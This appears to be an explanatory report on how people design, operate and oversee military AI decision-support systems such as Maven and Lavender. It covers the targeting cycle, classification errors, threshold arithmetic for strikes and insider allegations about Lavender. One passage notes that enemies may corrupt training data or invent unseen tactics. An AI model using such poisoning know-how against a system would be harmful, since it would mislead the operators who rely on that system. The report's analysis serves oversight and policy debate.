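# Human roles in designing, operating and maintaining military AI decision-support systems

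## What military decision-support systems do and where people take part

A military decision-support system is software that organises data, makes predictions or suggests options for a person who then decides. Armed forces use these systems to search satellite images, propose targets, plan supply runs and draft orders. Prediction here means filling in missing information from available data, so it includes labelling a vehicle in an image as a missile launcher as well as forecasting next week's fuel use.

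Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Machine learning has since replaced much of the work of writing rules by hand. Builders, meaning the people who design, train, integrate or update a system, now give a model large amounts of data, from which it learns patterns. The operators who use the system's outputs are members of the armed forces or civilian officials, and they often have no part in building it.

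### Six functions

Writers on the subject have no agreed definition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), settle on six functions and expect a system to perform all of them:

- *Ingest.* The system takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, weather, stock levels, orders and even social media posts, and connects them in one store that it keeps up to date.
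- *Generate.* From that store it produces information for a particular job. An air defender sees aircraft that might pose a threat and the units able to intercept them; a logistics planner sees which units are most likely to run short of ammunition.
- *Enable.* Users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
- *Automate.* The system carries out routine steps that follow a decision, such as formatting a fire order and sending it to an artillery unit once a person has approved it.
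- *Share.* It passes all or part of the store to other authorised users and filters out what they may not see.
- *Interface.* It exchanges data directly with older military software, so that nobody has to retype coordinates from one screen to another.

Most of the prediction happens under "generate". The other five are closer to data handling, which turns out to be the hard part. In both of the cases that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worked through, the main obstacle was obtaining data that individual units keep in slides and home-made spreadsheets, which looked harder than writing the software.

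Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, use a looser definition than the strict six-function test. Under theirs, a tool need only describe a situation, forecast what comes next, or recommend an action. A program that only matches faces against a database meets this definition but fails the six-function test. The looser definition is more useful for working out what people have to do, because someone acting on a narrow tool's score faces much the same problems as someone using a large platform.

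### The systems in use

The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform, which Palantir builds. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to drone footage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the working screen as a shared map on which computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. At US Central Command, the map drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts check the labels. An operator can then pick a detection, compare the available aircraft or guns by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

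Maven spread quickly after a poor start. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, in a test that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say did not go especially well, though within a few years a cell of about 20 people was doing targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in 2003. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency managed the programme, put the number of users at about 20,000, four times the figure a year earlier, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*. By early 2026 every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations) had licences. CSIS suggests roughly 80,000 users, but it extrapolates from Palantir's own claim that the user base doubles every six months, so the 2025 count is more reliable. Neither figure measures how much commanders rely on what Maven shows them.

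The Pentagon is treating Maven as permanent. In a memorandum of 9 March 2026, the deputy defense secretary told officials to make it a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, a status that brings steadier funding (DefenseScoop, 2026). By September, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, was describing Maven's extension to logistics, force readiness and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

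Israel's Gospel and Lavender have narrower functions. According to press accounts, Gospel proposes buildings to strike, and Lavender scores individual people as suspected fighters. Ukraine's Delta puts reports from drones, satellites and troops on a common digital map.

Some of these systems now include large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that they were added to Maven in late 2024, starting with Anthropic's Claude. The models let analysts ask questions in plain English, work through uploaded documents, and look for patterns across thousands of image detections. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would be used in Maven.

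### Who must act before force is used

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it does not choose, and may not know, the specific target or the exact moment of attack. The weapon reacts when its sensors detect something that fits a general profile. Such a weapon does not have to use AI, and Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications include landmines.

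If software mistakes a farmer's truck for a rocket launcher, an autonomous weapon will attack the truck unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person accepts the label and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore call the risk from the weapon direct and the risk from the decision-support system indirect. The ICRC likewise holds that a decision-support system can feed information to a weapon without making it autonomous, as long as a human being decides.

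Whether a system supports a decision or makes it depends more on settings and orders than on hardware. The American Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the system detects and selects a target but the operator must engage it, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. An operator who approves every suggestion without checking it is a harder case. Formally that person decides, but whether such approval amounts to human control is disputed.

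### The targeting cycle

Most of the argument over decision-support systems concerns targeting, a process that military staff begin long before an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides US targeting into six phases, some of which can run at the same time. US regional commands also keep a target database, an official record of places and what they are used for, and planners draw up strikes from it.

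| Phase | What people do | Where software contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander sets aims, priorities and limits | Little so far; computer wargames may shape the aims indirectly |
| 2. Target development | Analysts study possible targets, check them and rank them | Detects objects, connects reports, proposes and ranks targets |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners work out which weapon or other means would have the desired effect | Suggests munitions; may help to estimate harm to civilians |
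| 4. Decision and force assignment | The commander decides and the staff assigns units | Lists available units and ranks them |
| 5. Planning and execution | Units plan in detail and carry out the attack | Tracks the target; transmits orders after approval |
| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts judge whether the attack worked | Reviews damage reports; drafts a new target list |

The right-hand column combines Blanchard and Bruun's survey with the accounts of Maven by CSIS and Klare. The phase 3 entry is the most debatable. Stanley told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven generates courses of action that include the munition to use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing about air strikes four months later, doubt that software can reliably match weapons to targets and would leave that work to experienced planners.

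A deliberate target is one that planners know about early enough to check and schedule. A dynamic target is one that they find too late for that, or that they knew about but left out of the current plan. The staff handles dynamic targets during operations. The U.S. Air Force treats it as a mistake, in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, to equate deliberate targets with fixed ones and dynamic targets with mobile ones. Planners can schedule attacks on most things that move, and a building may be a dynamic target if analysts discover it too late to schedule an attack.

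For American air strikes, the deliberate targeting process takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day, and the target list closes 36 hours before then. Commanders reserve only a small number of aircraft for dynamic targets. The deliberate process leaves more time for checking, but the extra time does not protect people if the checks rely on outdated records. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a planner who still works from an old spreadsheet after colleagues elsewhere have moved a target to the no-strike list.

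### Two kinds of error

A false positive occurs when the software reports something that is not there, for example by marking a civilian as a combatant. A false negative occurs when it misses something that is there, such as a combatant or a launcher under a net.

An invented example shows why false positives and false negatives need separate counts. A division has 20 artillery batteries, and 4 of them will run out of shells within two days. The system flags 6 batteries, 3 of which are about to run out. It has made 3 false positives and 1 false negative, so it is right about 16 of the 20 batteries, or 80 percent. A system that never flagged any battery would also be right about 80 percent of them, but it would be useless because it would miss all 4 shortages.

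The errors also differ in their consequences. A false positive here sends a truck to a battery that could have waited, while a false negative leaves guns unable to fire during a battle. In targeting, a false positive may kill civilians, and a false negative may leave a launcher free to fire. Software cannot calculate how many of one error to accept to avoid one of the other unless somebody has first put a value on each.

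Some predictions will remain harder than others even with better software. An earlier CSET study distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. The ammunition forecast involves both kinds. Dividing a known stock by a known rate of fire is arithmetic, but tomorrow's rate of fire depends partly on what the enemy does.

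### Four human tasks

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". People also specify what a decision-support system should predict, maintain the system and take responsibility for the result. They do all of this work even where no shooting is involved.

To supply ammunition, for example, Army staff now forecast the need, collect stock reports that look up to 72 hours ahead, write an order and plan the deliveries, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The two researchers propose that Maven continuously update a draft order for a commander to review and send. Stanley said the war with Iran had shown that the Pentagon lacked a good way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions.

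Before such a tool can forecast anything, somebody has to specify what "run out" means. It could mean no shells at all, less than a day's supply, or none of the one guided type that the next mission requires. The forecast could look 24 or 72 hours ahead, and could use either unit reports or a count of the rounds fired. Somebody must also decide what counts as a correct forecast. If a warning goes out, a truck arrives and the battery never runs out, a careless specification would record the warning as a false alarm and the next version would be trained not to warn in similar cases.

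An officer acting on the forecast needs knowledge and priorities that the forecast lacks. Suppose two batteries will be short by tomorrow night and there are only enough trucks to supply one. The officer has to decide which attack matters more and how much danger the drivers should face on the road. The officer may also have reason to doubt the forecast, perhaps because one battery always understates its stock, and may call to ask. Operators also need to learn to use the software, and the Army is preparing a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

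The system's output will then gradually become less reliable if people don't maintain it. For example, a battery may receive a gun that fires faster than its old one, a clerk may rename a spreadsheet column, or the tempo of the war may change so that last year's consumption is no longer a useful guide. Maintenance means noticing such changes and correcting the data, the model or the instructions for use. CSET recommends that units regularly certify their use of these systems, share performance figures with data scientists, and record both software flaws and user mistakes. This work falls to operators as much as to builders, since operators are usually the first to see a strange number.

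When an artillery battery runs out of shells during a fire mission, someone has to explain why to a superior. The cause may be the officer who sent the trucks elsewhere, the unit that misreported its stock, or an engineer who decided to count shells in transit as shells on hand. For attacks, the law already assigns some of the responsibility. The ICRC insists that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible, and in a submission to the United Nations it adds that people must judge the lawfulness of attacks they "plan, decide upon or execute". This clearly applies to a commander, but it is much less clear that it applies to the engineer.

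## Prediction, judgment and the case that AI makes people more important

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argue for a complement view of military AI, in which a machine that takes over one part of a job makes the remaining parts more valuable. Much writing on military AI instead assumes a substitution view, in which machines take over the work of soldiers and staff officers, and wars speed up because people no longer slow them down. Goldfarb and Lindsay set out their argument in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), written for the Brookings Institution, and developed it in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), in the journal *International Security*.

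### The argument step by step

1. Every decision combines data, prediction, judgment and action.
2. Machine learning has made prediction better, faster and cheaper.
3. When something gets cheaper, its complements (the things people use along with it) become more valuable. Cheap bread is good for sellers of butter.
4. The complements of prediction are data and judgment.
5. In war, reliable data is sparse and judgment is difficult.
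6. A military that relies more on AI will therefore depend more on people to choose which data to collect, which predictions to make and which decisions to take.

Judgment in this argument means specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each outcome would be. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives the example of an umbrella. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet and how much they dislike carrying it. In a military operation, the payoffs include the objectives and the rules of engagement, which limit when troops may use force.

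The four components correspond to the steps of the "OODA loop" in military writing (observe, orient, decide, act). Goldfarb and Lindsay read military history as the automation of one part after another. Engines and long-range guns automated much of the acting, and digital sensors and networks then automated much of the observing. Each change put new strain on the parts people still did. Guided munitions, for instance, let smaller forces hit more precisely but required more complex command. AI now automates part of the orienting, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to put new strain on judgment.

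In a passage that OODA Loop quotes, the 2022 article calls AI's overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate" and says that armed forces will make more predictions but won't necessarily perform better.

### Which tasks suit machines

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that machines will take over some military work completely. For each task, they ask whether good data is plentiful and whether people can define in advance what they want. The table below gives their verdicts and general examples, along with specific tasks added for this report as illustrations.

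| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | **Automation advantage:** logistics and administration. *Task: reordering spare parts for a base in peacetime* | **Automation risk:** targeting error. *Task: picking out real warheads among decoys of an unknown design* |
| **Difficult judgment** | **Human-machine teaming:** intelligence and planning. *Task: searching a month of drone footage to decide which armed group to watch* | **Human advantage:** strategy and command. *Task: deciding whether to accept a ceasefire* |

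Automation is risky when the goal is clear and the data is poor, because the machine can act on a bad prediction without anyone thinking about it. The decoy task comes from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. Lindsay recounts that Parnas pointed out two problems: the designers would have to make assumptions about weapons that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and they could not test the system realistically before then.

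A task can also move between cells. Goldfarb and Lindsay put logistics in the automation cell because peacetime bureaucracy gives it structure. In wartime, ammunition forecasting moves towards the "automation risk" cell because its data becomes less reliable, and someone has to notice the change.

Sorting by task partly addresses the complaint by Wood and colleagues that military debates treat very different systems as one thing called "AI". The claim that AI makes people more important is still too general, since it mostly doesn't hold for one cell of the table.

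To assess whether data and clear goals are scarce in war, Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell listed for tasks that suit machine learning. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of examples, clear feedback, and a subject that doesn't change quickly. He finds only one that looks easier to meet in war, a tolerance for error, and even that doesn't hold in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. He adds that if AI speeds up war, it will also speed up the changes that make its training data obsolete.

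This argument is convincing for war as a whole but less so for the repetitive tasks within it. Drones filming the same front for a year will record the same types of vehicle thousands of times. Lindsay accepts that military software works well on stable, well-defined problems, and that these are more common in limited wars.

### Who gets to judge

If people can write down in advance what to do in each situation, one act of judgment can cover thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this encourages militaries to concentrate authority at the top. For example, a commander might decide once that a battery should fire at any rocket heading for a town, and the machine would then apply that rule to each rocket. If the right response depends on details that nobody could list beforehand, someone has to judge each prediction as it arrives, which spreads authority to more junior people. Goldfarb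 and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, while the treatment of diabetes or depression varies from patient to patient.

They expect authority in war mostly to become more decentralized. They borrow General Charles Krulak's idea of the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose small choices can have large political consequences. A corporal using AI would also have to assess whether the data behind a prediction is reliable, and sometimes repair the software. Headquarters, which have already grown as intelligence data has increased, would need better-educated people and more coordination between units and allies who want different things.

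James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, agrees in an essay for CSIS that people will matter more. But he also expects that senior commanders, able to follow a small unit's fight from far away through live data, will be tempted to run it themselves. He calls such commanders "tactical generals". Junior officers would then get less practice at hard decisions, which would hurt them when jamming cut their link to headquarters. Johnson doubts that recruitment and training can relieve the pressure on them.

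Goldfarb and Lindsay see some of this danger too, and warn that political leaders may become involved in tactical details. But if AI can push authority both up and down, the theory predicts little until someone specifies which decisions a force has written down as rules. Neither essay measures who made which decisions before and after a force adopted a system.

### What an enemy would attack

A military that depends on data and judgment gives its enemies a reason to attack both. An enemy can spoil the data by spreading false reports, tampering with the material a model learns from, or inventing tactics that appear nowhere in it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to make judgment harder by presenting targets that are morally controversial to strike, challenging the norms that make force legitimate, and dividing allies. They therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, whereas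 people who expect machines to replace soldiers tend to predict faster wars.

The evidence for this is only suggestive, and neither of the following examples shows an enemy defeating a prediction model. Johnson recalls that Shiite militia fighters used off-the-shelf software in 2009 to hack into unsecured video from American Predator drones, but they read the data and did not corrupt it. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) cites research in which militants under drone attack tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians, which fits the idea that a side losing one kind of contest will start another.

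Lindsay also points to Ukraine, where both sides use drones and the war has remained one of attrition. This counts against the expectation that automation brings quick victories. The example supports his explanation less strongly, because a war can drag on for many reasons other than attacks on judgment.

### When better predictions make judgment less valuable

Goldfarb's own work in economics complicates the comparison with bread and butter. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models a person choosing between a safe action and a risky one. The person may also notice a hidden advantage or disadvantage of the risky action, which the paper counts as judgment.

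An invented example of a convoy choosing between two roads shows how the model works. The long road is worth 5 points whatever happens. The short road is worth 6 points if it is clear and 0 if there is an ambush, and the two are equally likely.

- *Without a forecast*, the short road is worth 3 on average, so the commander takes the long one. Noticing a hidden cost of the short road changes nothing, because the convoy wasn't going to use it. A hidden advantage could change the decision. If the short road also passes a second unit that needs shells, a clear run might be worth 11. The average is then 5.5, and the short road becomes the better choice.
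- *With a reliable forecast that the short road is clear*, the commander takes it. The hidden advantage no longer matters, because the convoy is going that way anyway. A hidden cost does matter. If the trucks would block the only route for ambulances, the trip might be worth just 1, and the commander should go back to the long road.

Better prediction therefore makes it more valuable to notice reasons against a risky action and less valuable to notice reasons for it. In most targeting decisions, striking is the risky choice and waiting is the safe one, so as software gets better at finding targets, staff who can see why a strike would be a mistake become more valuable and staff who are good at arguing for strikes become less so. The opposite could be true on a ship that may be under missile attack, where holding fire is the risky choice.

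Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) find in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* that prediction and judgment are complements only as long as judgment isn't too difficult. Judgment here means working out what each outcome would be worth, which takes effort. A perfect forecast is no use to a commander who cannot say which outcome would be better. This condition is awkward for Goldfarb and Lindsay's military argument, which depends on judgment in war being very difficult. In the hardest decisions, people may remain as important as before, but AI may not make them more important.

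People also have limited attention. In the model from *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, someone who oversees more kinds of decision judges each less well. The best policy is to oversee the cases where judgment is worth most and follow the machine's prediction in the rest, including some that the person would have decided better. The person keeps formal authority over the cases left to the machine, but the machine has what Agrawal and colleagues call real authority. If cases that reward judgment become more common, the person should concentrate on fewer kinds of case and leave more to the machine. A military could therefore value human judgment more and still apply it to a smaller range of decisions, even if nobody is lazy or trusts the machine too much.

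### Is ranking targets prediction or judgment?

Labelling a truck is a prediction, but ranking targets also requires value judgments. Suppose software estimates a 90 percent chance that building A is an ammunition store and a 60 percent chance that building B is a headquarters. If a headquarters and a store are equally valuable, A comes first. If a headquarters is worth more than one and a half times as much as a store, B comes first, because 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Imagery cannot show how much each is worth. A sensible ranking would also have to give some weight to the civilians nearby.

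A commander may have set these weights, or an engineer may have typed in a default. Goldfarb and Lindsay could rightly reply that this is still human judgment, made in advance. But then AI has increased the importance of whoever chose the weights, perhaps months earlier, and not of the officer who reads the list.

The software may also have inferred the weights from targets that earlier commanders picked, in which case it is predicting their judgment. Agrawal and colleagues foresaw in 2018 that whenever a person overruled a machine, the intervention would become data, and that with enough data prediction could replace judgment. They thought that rare events and privacy would limit this by keeping data scarce, and that workers who expected to be replaced might sabotage the training. Strike approvals in a long air campaign are much more exposed to this kind of replacement than decisions to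 go to war, which are too rare to provide enough data.

The thesis may be true only by definition. Goldfarb described judgment in a seminar as "anything that affects a decision other than prediction or data", according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Can Lead to Better Predictions*. In the 2018 model, the three economists similarly define it as an intervention that nobody can describe, though they admit that this definition is useful only in a static context. If judgment is whatever machines cannot yet do, no advance in AI could show that machines exercise judgment. It is better to define judgment as the choice of payoffs, because one can then ask who chose the payoffs in a particular system.

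Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that judgment remains human because generative AI also relies on statistical prediction. This describes how language models produce text, but it doesn't settle how that text affects a decision. If a model offers a commander three ways to attack and leaves out waiting a day, the commander still exercises judgment in choosing among the attacks, but the omission has already narrowed the choice.

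Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) summarises an article in which Elise Annett and James Giordano call military AI systems "epistemic actors", because they determine which data is valuable and present options to commanders. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system". Johnson expects machine prediction and human judgment to blur into a continuum. That seems right for target rankings and draft plans, though other tasks could still be clearly one or the other.

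A later paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), contains a partial reply. It distinguishes two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to see that something is worth doing or improving, and payoff judgment is the ability to know what to do with a result. Someone drafting a document with a language model needs the first to see what is worth writing about and the second to tell whether the draft serves its purpose. In the paper's model, better tools always make opportunity judgment more valuable. They usually make payoff judgment more valuable too, but not if people respond by cutting their effort so much that the work succeeds less often.

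They also argue that better tools can make full automation less attractive. To automate a task completely, people have to fix both kinds of judgment in advance, and small losses then compound. For example, a planner who has an 80 percent chance of spotting another improvement at each round of revision will make four improvements on average before running out of ideas, while an automated system with a 72 percent chance will make only about 2.6.

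But this result depends on assuming that automated judgment is no better than a person's. If the system had an 88 percent chance, it would make more than seven improvements. Experiments are needed to find out whether software or a tired staff is better at spotting options at night, because the model rules out the possibility that software is better.

The thesis is stronger as a claim about authority. Lindsay wrote in *The More Dismal Science* that the highest form of judgment in national security is "deciding what is worth killing and dying for", and that AI cannot do it. A language model can write an answer to that question, but it has no authority to commit a country to the answer. This version of the thesis is about who is entitled to decide, so it doesn't depend on what software was unable to do in 2024. However, political leaders could keep the right to decide and still accept nearly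 everything their software proposes.

### Do staff cuts refute the thesis?

In one XVIII Airborne Corps cell, about 20 people did targeting work that had once taken 2,000, which looks like substitution. Goldfarb and Lindsay never denied that some jobs would go, but they wrote that earlier military technologies had often shifted labour to other parts of the decision process without fully eliminating it.

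Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, give a reason this might happen again. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can concentrate on the remaining tasks, which can become more valuable because everything else depends on them. Counting the tasks a machine could do will then overstate how many people it displaces.

The precedents that Agrawal and colleagues cite in their 2025 paper suggest that the effect may not last. Cash machines led to more jobs in retail banking, but the telephone company AT&T fully automated call switching over nearly a century.

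"More important" can mean that each person's judgment matters more or that more people are needed. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each handles a hundred times as much, so each person's judgment matters far more than before. In that sense the cut supports Goldfarb and Lindsay. It counts against their expectation of larger headquarters, unless the work has shifted to data engineers, contractors and the analysts who check labels. A headcount of one cell cannot show whether it has. There would be strong evidence against the thesis if the total across all those posts fell, targeting got no worse, and the quality of the remaining people's judgment made no difference.

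## Choosing what the system predicts and how sure it must be

Officers and builders exercise much of the judgment in a decision-support system before any operator uses it. They write its specification, which sets what it predicts, from which data, and what counts as a correct answer. They also set its threshold, the score above which someone passes a prediction on or acts on it.

### From an aim to a green light

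In December 2024, the Washington Post reported an Israeli soldier's account of a simple tool for estimating how many people remained in an area. His unit had orders to estimate the civilian casualties from bombing about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 percent or less, a traffic light turned green and the building could go to a commander, who decided whether to bomb it.

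The soldier objected that the method missed children without phones, and phones that were off or out of power. These omissions could cause a large error. Suppose a district has 1,000 residents, half of them children, and that every adult has a phone, no child has one, and half the phones are off or dead. If 800 people are still at home, 400 of them adults, only 200 phones reach the tower. The tool reports 20 percent occupancy and the light turns green, and a commander who sees only the light cannot tell that 80 percent of the residents are still there.

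Not every error in such data makes a strike more likely. Human Rights Watch (2024) found population figures for Gaza that the Israeli military had apparently posted online by mistake and that matched a ten-year-old census. Gaza's population had grown since then, so dividing the number of people still in a district by the old figure would make the district look fuller than it was. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the figures for.

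Specifying a system involves five choices. Who makes them varies between armed forces, so the middle column is only a rough guide.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the military aim into a measurable question | Commanders and legal advisers, with builders | Whether the system looks for fighters or for anyone linked to an armed group |
| Choose a stand-in for what nobody can observe | Intelligence staff and data scientists | Which people and objects leave a trace that the system can count |
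| Choose the classes and the examples that define them | Data scientists and the people who label data | What the model can recognise and what it will confuse |
| Set the threshold | Officers, or commanders through their orders | How long the list is and how many entries are wrong |
| Decide what the user will see | Interface designers | Whether an operator can notice doubt or trace a prediction to its source |

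Operators can make some of these choices themselves. Wood and colleagues report Palantir's claim that its MetaConstellation platform sends alerts according to rules that users define. CSET recommends that commanders prepare their forces to adjust software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. An operator who writes an alert rule or changes a threshold is helping to specify the system, and a unit that keeps no record of these changes will struggle to explain its results later.

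### Stand-ins, classes and examples

Most of what a targeting staff wants to know is hidden, so the system has to predict it from observable signs. According to the Washington Post, Israeli builders trained an image-recognition model to find a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. The model cut a week of searching satellite photographs to 30 minutes. But the prediction fails if a farmer buys the same fabric or Hamas changes its supplier. Words can be equally unreliable, since Hamas members often said "watermelon" when they meant a bomb, and the software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit.

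Proxies are harder to check when the system makes predictions about people. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes software that uses a person's contacts to predict their links to a terrorist organisation or their rank within it. A militant's brother or doctor may have many of the same contacts as the militant.

The list of classes limits what a model can identify. In July 2017 Colonel Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven, said its first models would concentrate on 38 classes of object, chosen especially for the fight against Islamic State. If such a list included trucks but not ambulances, the model would label an ambulance as a truck or miss it, and changing the confidence threshold could not correct that. Adding the class would require many labelled aerial images of ambulances, so someone has to decide whether the distinction is worth the work.

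A scenario in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) shows how the classes a system can predict and the way it displays its predictions can affect an officer's judgment. An officer guarding a military camp studies aerial images of people moving nearby. The system gives "playing" and "running" similar scores and "digging" a somewhat lower one, and lists the features behind its prediction. The officer concludes that the people are children at play. If the builders had left out "playing", the officer would have had to choose between running and digging, and people digging beside a camp could be burying a bomb. If the screen had shown only the top label, the officer would not have known how close the scores were. The scenario illustrates a design and does not test whether real officers would use the scores well.

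### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a person is a combatant, C_fp the cost of a wrongful strike (a false positive), and C_fn the cost of missing a real combatant (a false negative). A strike is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Striking is therefore better when (1 − p) × C_fp is less than p × C_fn, which rearranges to:

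p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Someone who considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a miss should set the threshold at 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. For a ship that may be under missile attack, a miss might be four times as bad as firing at nothing, which gives a threshold of 0.2.

The figure of nine is a human judgment, and it should change with the situation. If a patrol can look again tomorrow, a miss today does little harm, so the threshold should rise.

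The rule assumes that a correct strike does no harm, which is rarely true of an air strike on a house. Let H be the harm to other people in the building, measured on the same scale as the other costs and equally likely whether or not the target is a combatant. The threshold becomes (C_fp + H) / (C_fp + C_fn). With costs of 9 and 1, an H of 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95. Once H reaches 1, the harm to bystanders equals the cost of letting a real combatant go, and no degree of certainty about the target can justify the strike.

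The rule also fails if the scores are not true probabilities. A score of 0.9 has to mean that about 90 of every 100 people with that score are combatants. Many models rank people fairly well but produce scores that are not probabilities in this sense. If only 60 of the 100 are combatants, an officer who strikes at 0.9 is in effect treating a wrongful strike as only one and a half times as bad as a miss, whatever the officer believes.

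A system can have two thresholds and send the uncertain cases between them to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) develops this method for civilian uses such as fraud detection and deciding whether two records refer to the same person, but it also assumes that the scores are true probabilities. For strikes on people, it would be safer to use only the lower threshold, discarding unlikely cases below it and having analysts examine everyone above it.

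### Why an accurate system can produce a bad list

The numbers in this example are invented. A territory has 500,000 adults, of whom 10,000 are combatants. At a loose threshold, a system finds 90 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. At a strict threshold, it finds 60 percent and wrongly flags 0.2 percent.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 9,000 | 6,000 |
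| Civilians flagged | 9,800 | 980 |
| Total flagged | 18,800 | 6,980 |
| Combatants as a share of those flagged | 48% | 86% |
| Combatants missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 97.8% | 99.0% |

At the loose threshold, the system correctly classifies 97.8 percent of all adults, yet fewer than half of the people on its list are combatants. Civilians outnumber combatants by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among civilians puts thousands of them on the list. As with the artillery batteries, overall accuracy doesn't show how reliable the list is, because a system that flagged nobody would be 98 percent accurate. A commander therefore needs to know what share of the people on the list are combatants.

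Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds 11,820 people, of whom only 3,000 (about 25 percent) are combatants. A force that tested its system at the strict threshold and later loosened it could keep quoting the 86 percent from that test, even though about three in four of the people added were not combatants.

If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a miss, even the strict list is not good enough to act on directly. Its 980 wrongful strikes and 4,000 misses add up to 980 × 9 + 4,000 = 12,820 penalty points, compared with 10,000 for missing every combatant. A threshold of 0.9 requires each person on the list to have at least a 90 percent chance of being a combatant, so at least 90 percent of the people on it should be combatants. The strict list could still be a useful starting point for analysts.

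### Lavender: what insiders allege

Almost everything public about Israel's Lavender system comes from either anonymous insiders or the Israeli military. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation published with the Israeli outlet Local Call, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found the system 90 percent accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

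One of the six, a senior officer whom the magazine calls B., said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, and when the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man. He said many of the mistakes happened because militants had given their phone to a son or brother.

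Another source, who had worked with the data scientists, said they had included civil defence workers among the training examples of Hamas operatives. If so, they trained the model to recognise militants partly on data about civilians.

The officers also alleged that the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. That would mean the army set the acceptable harm to bystanders in advance for a whole class of targets.

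The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, also reported that Lavender gave people a percentage score. It reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. Two people said that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

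### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces told the Guardian in April 2024 that they do not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. They called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack.

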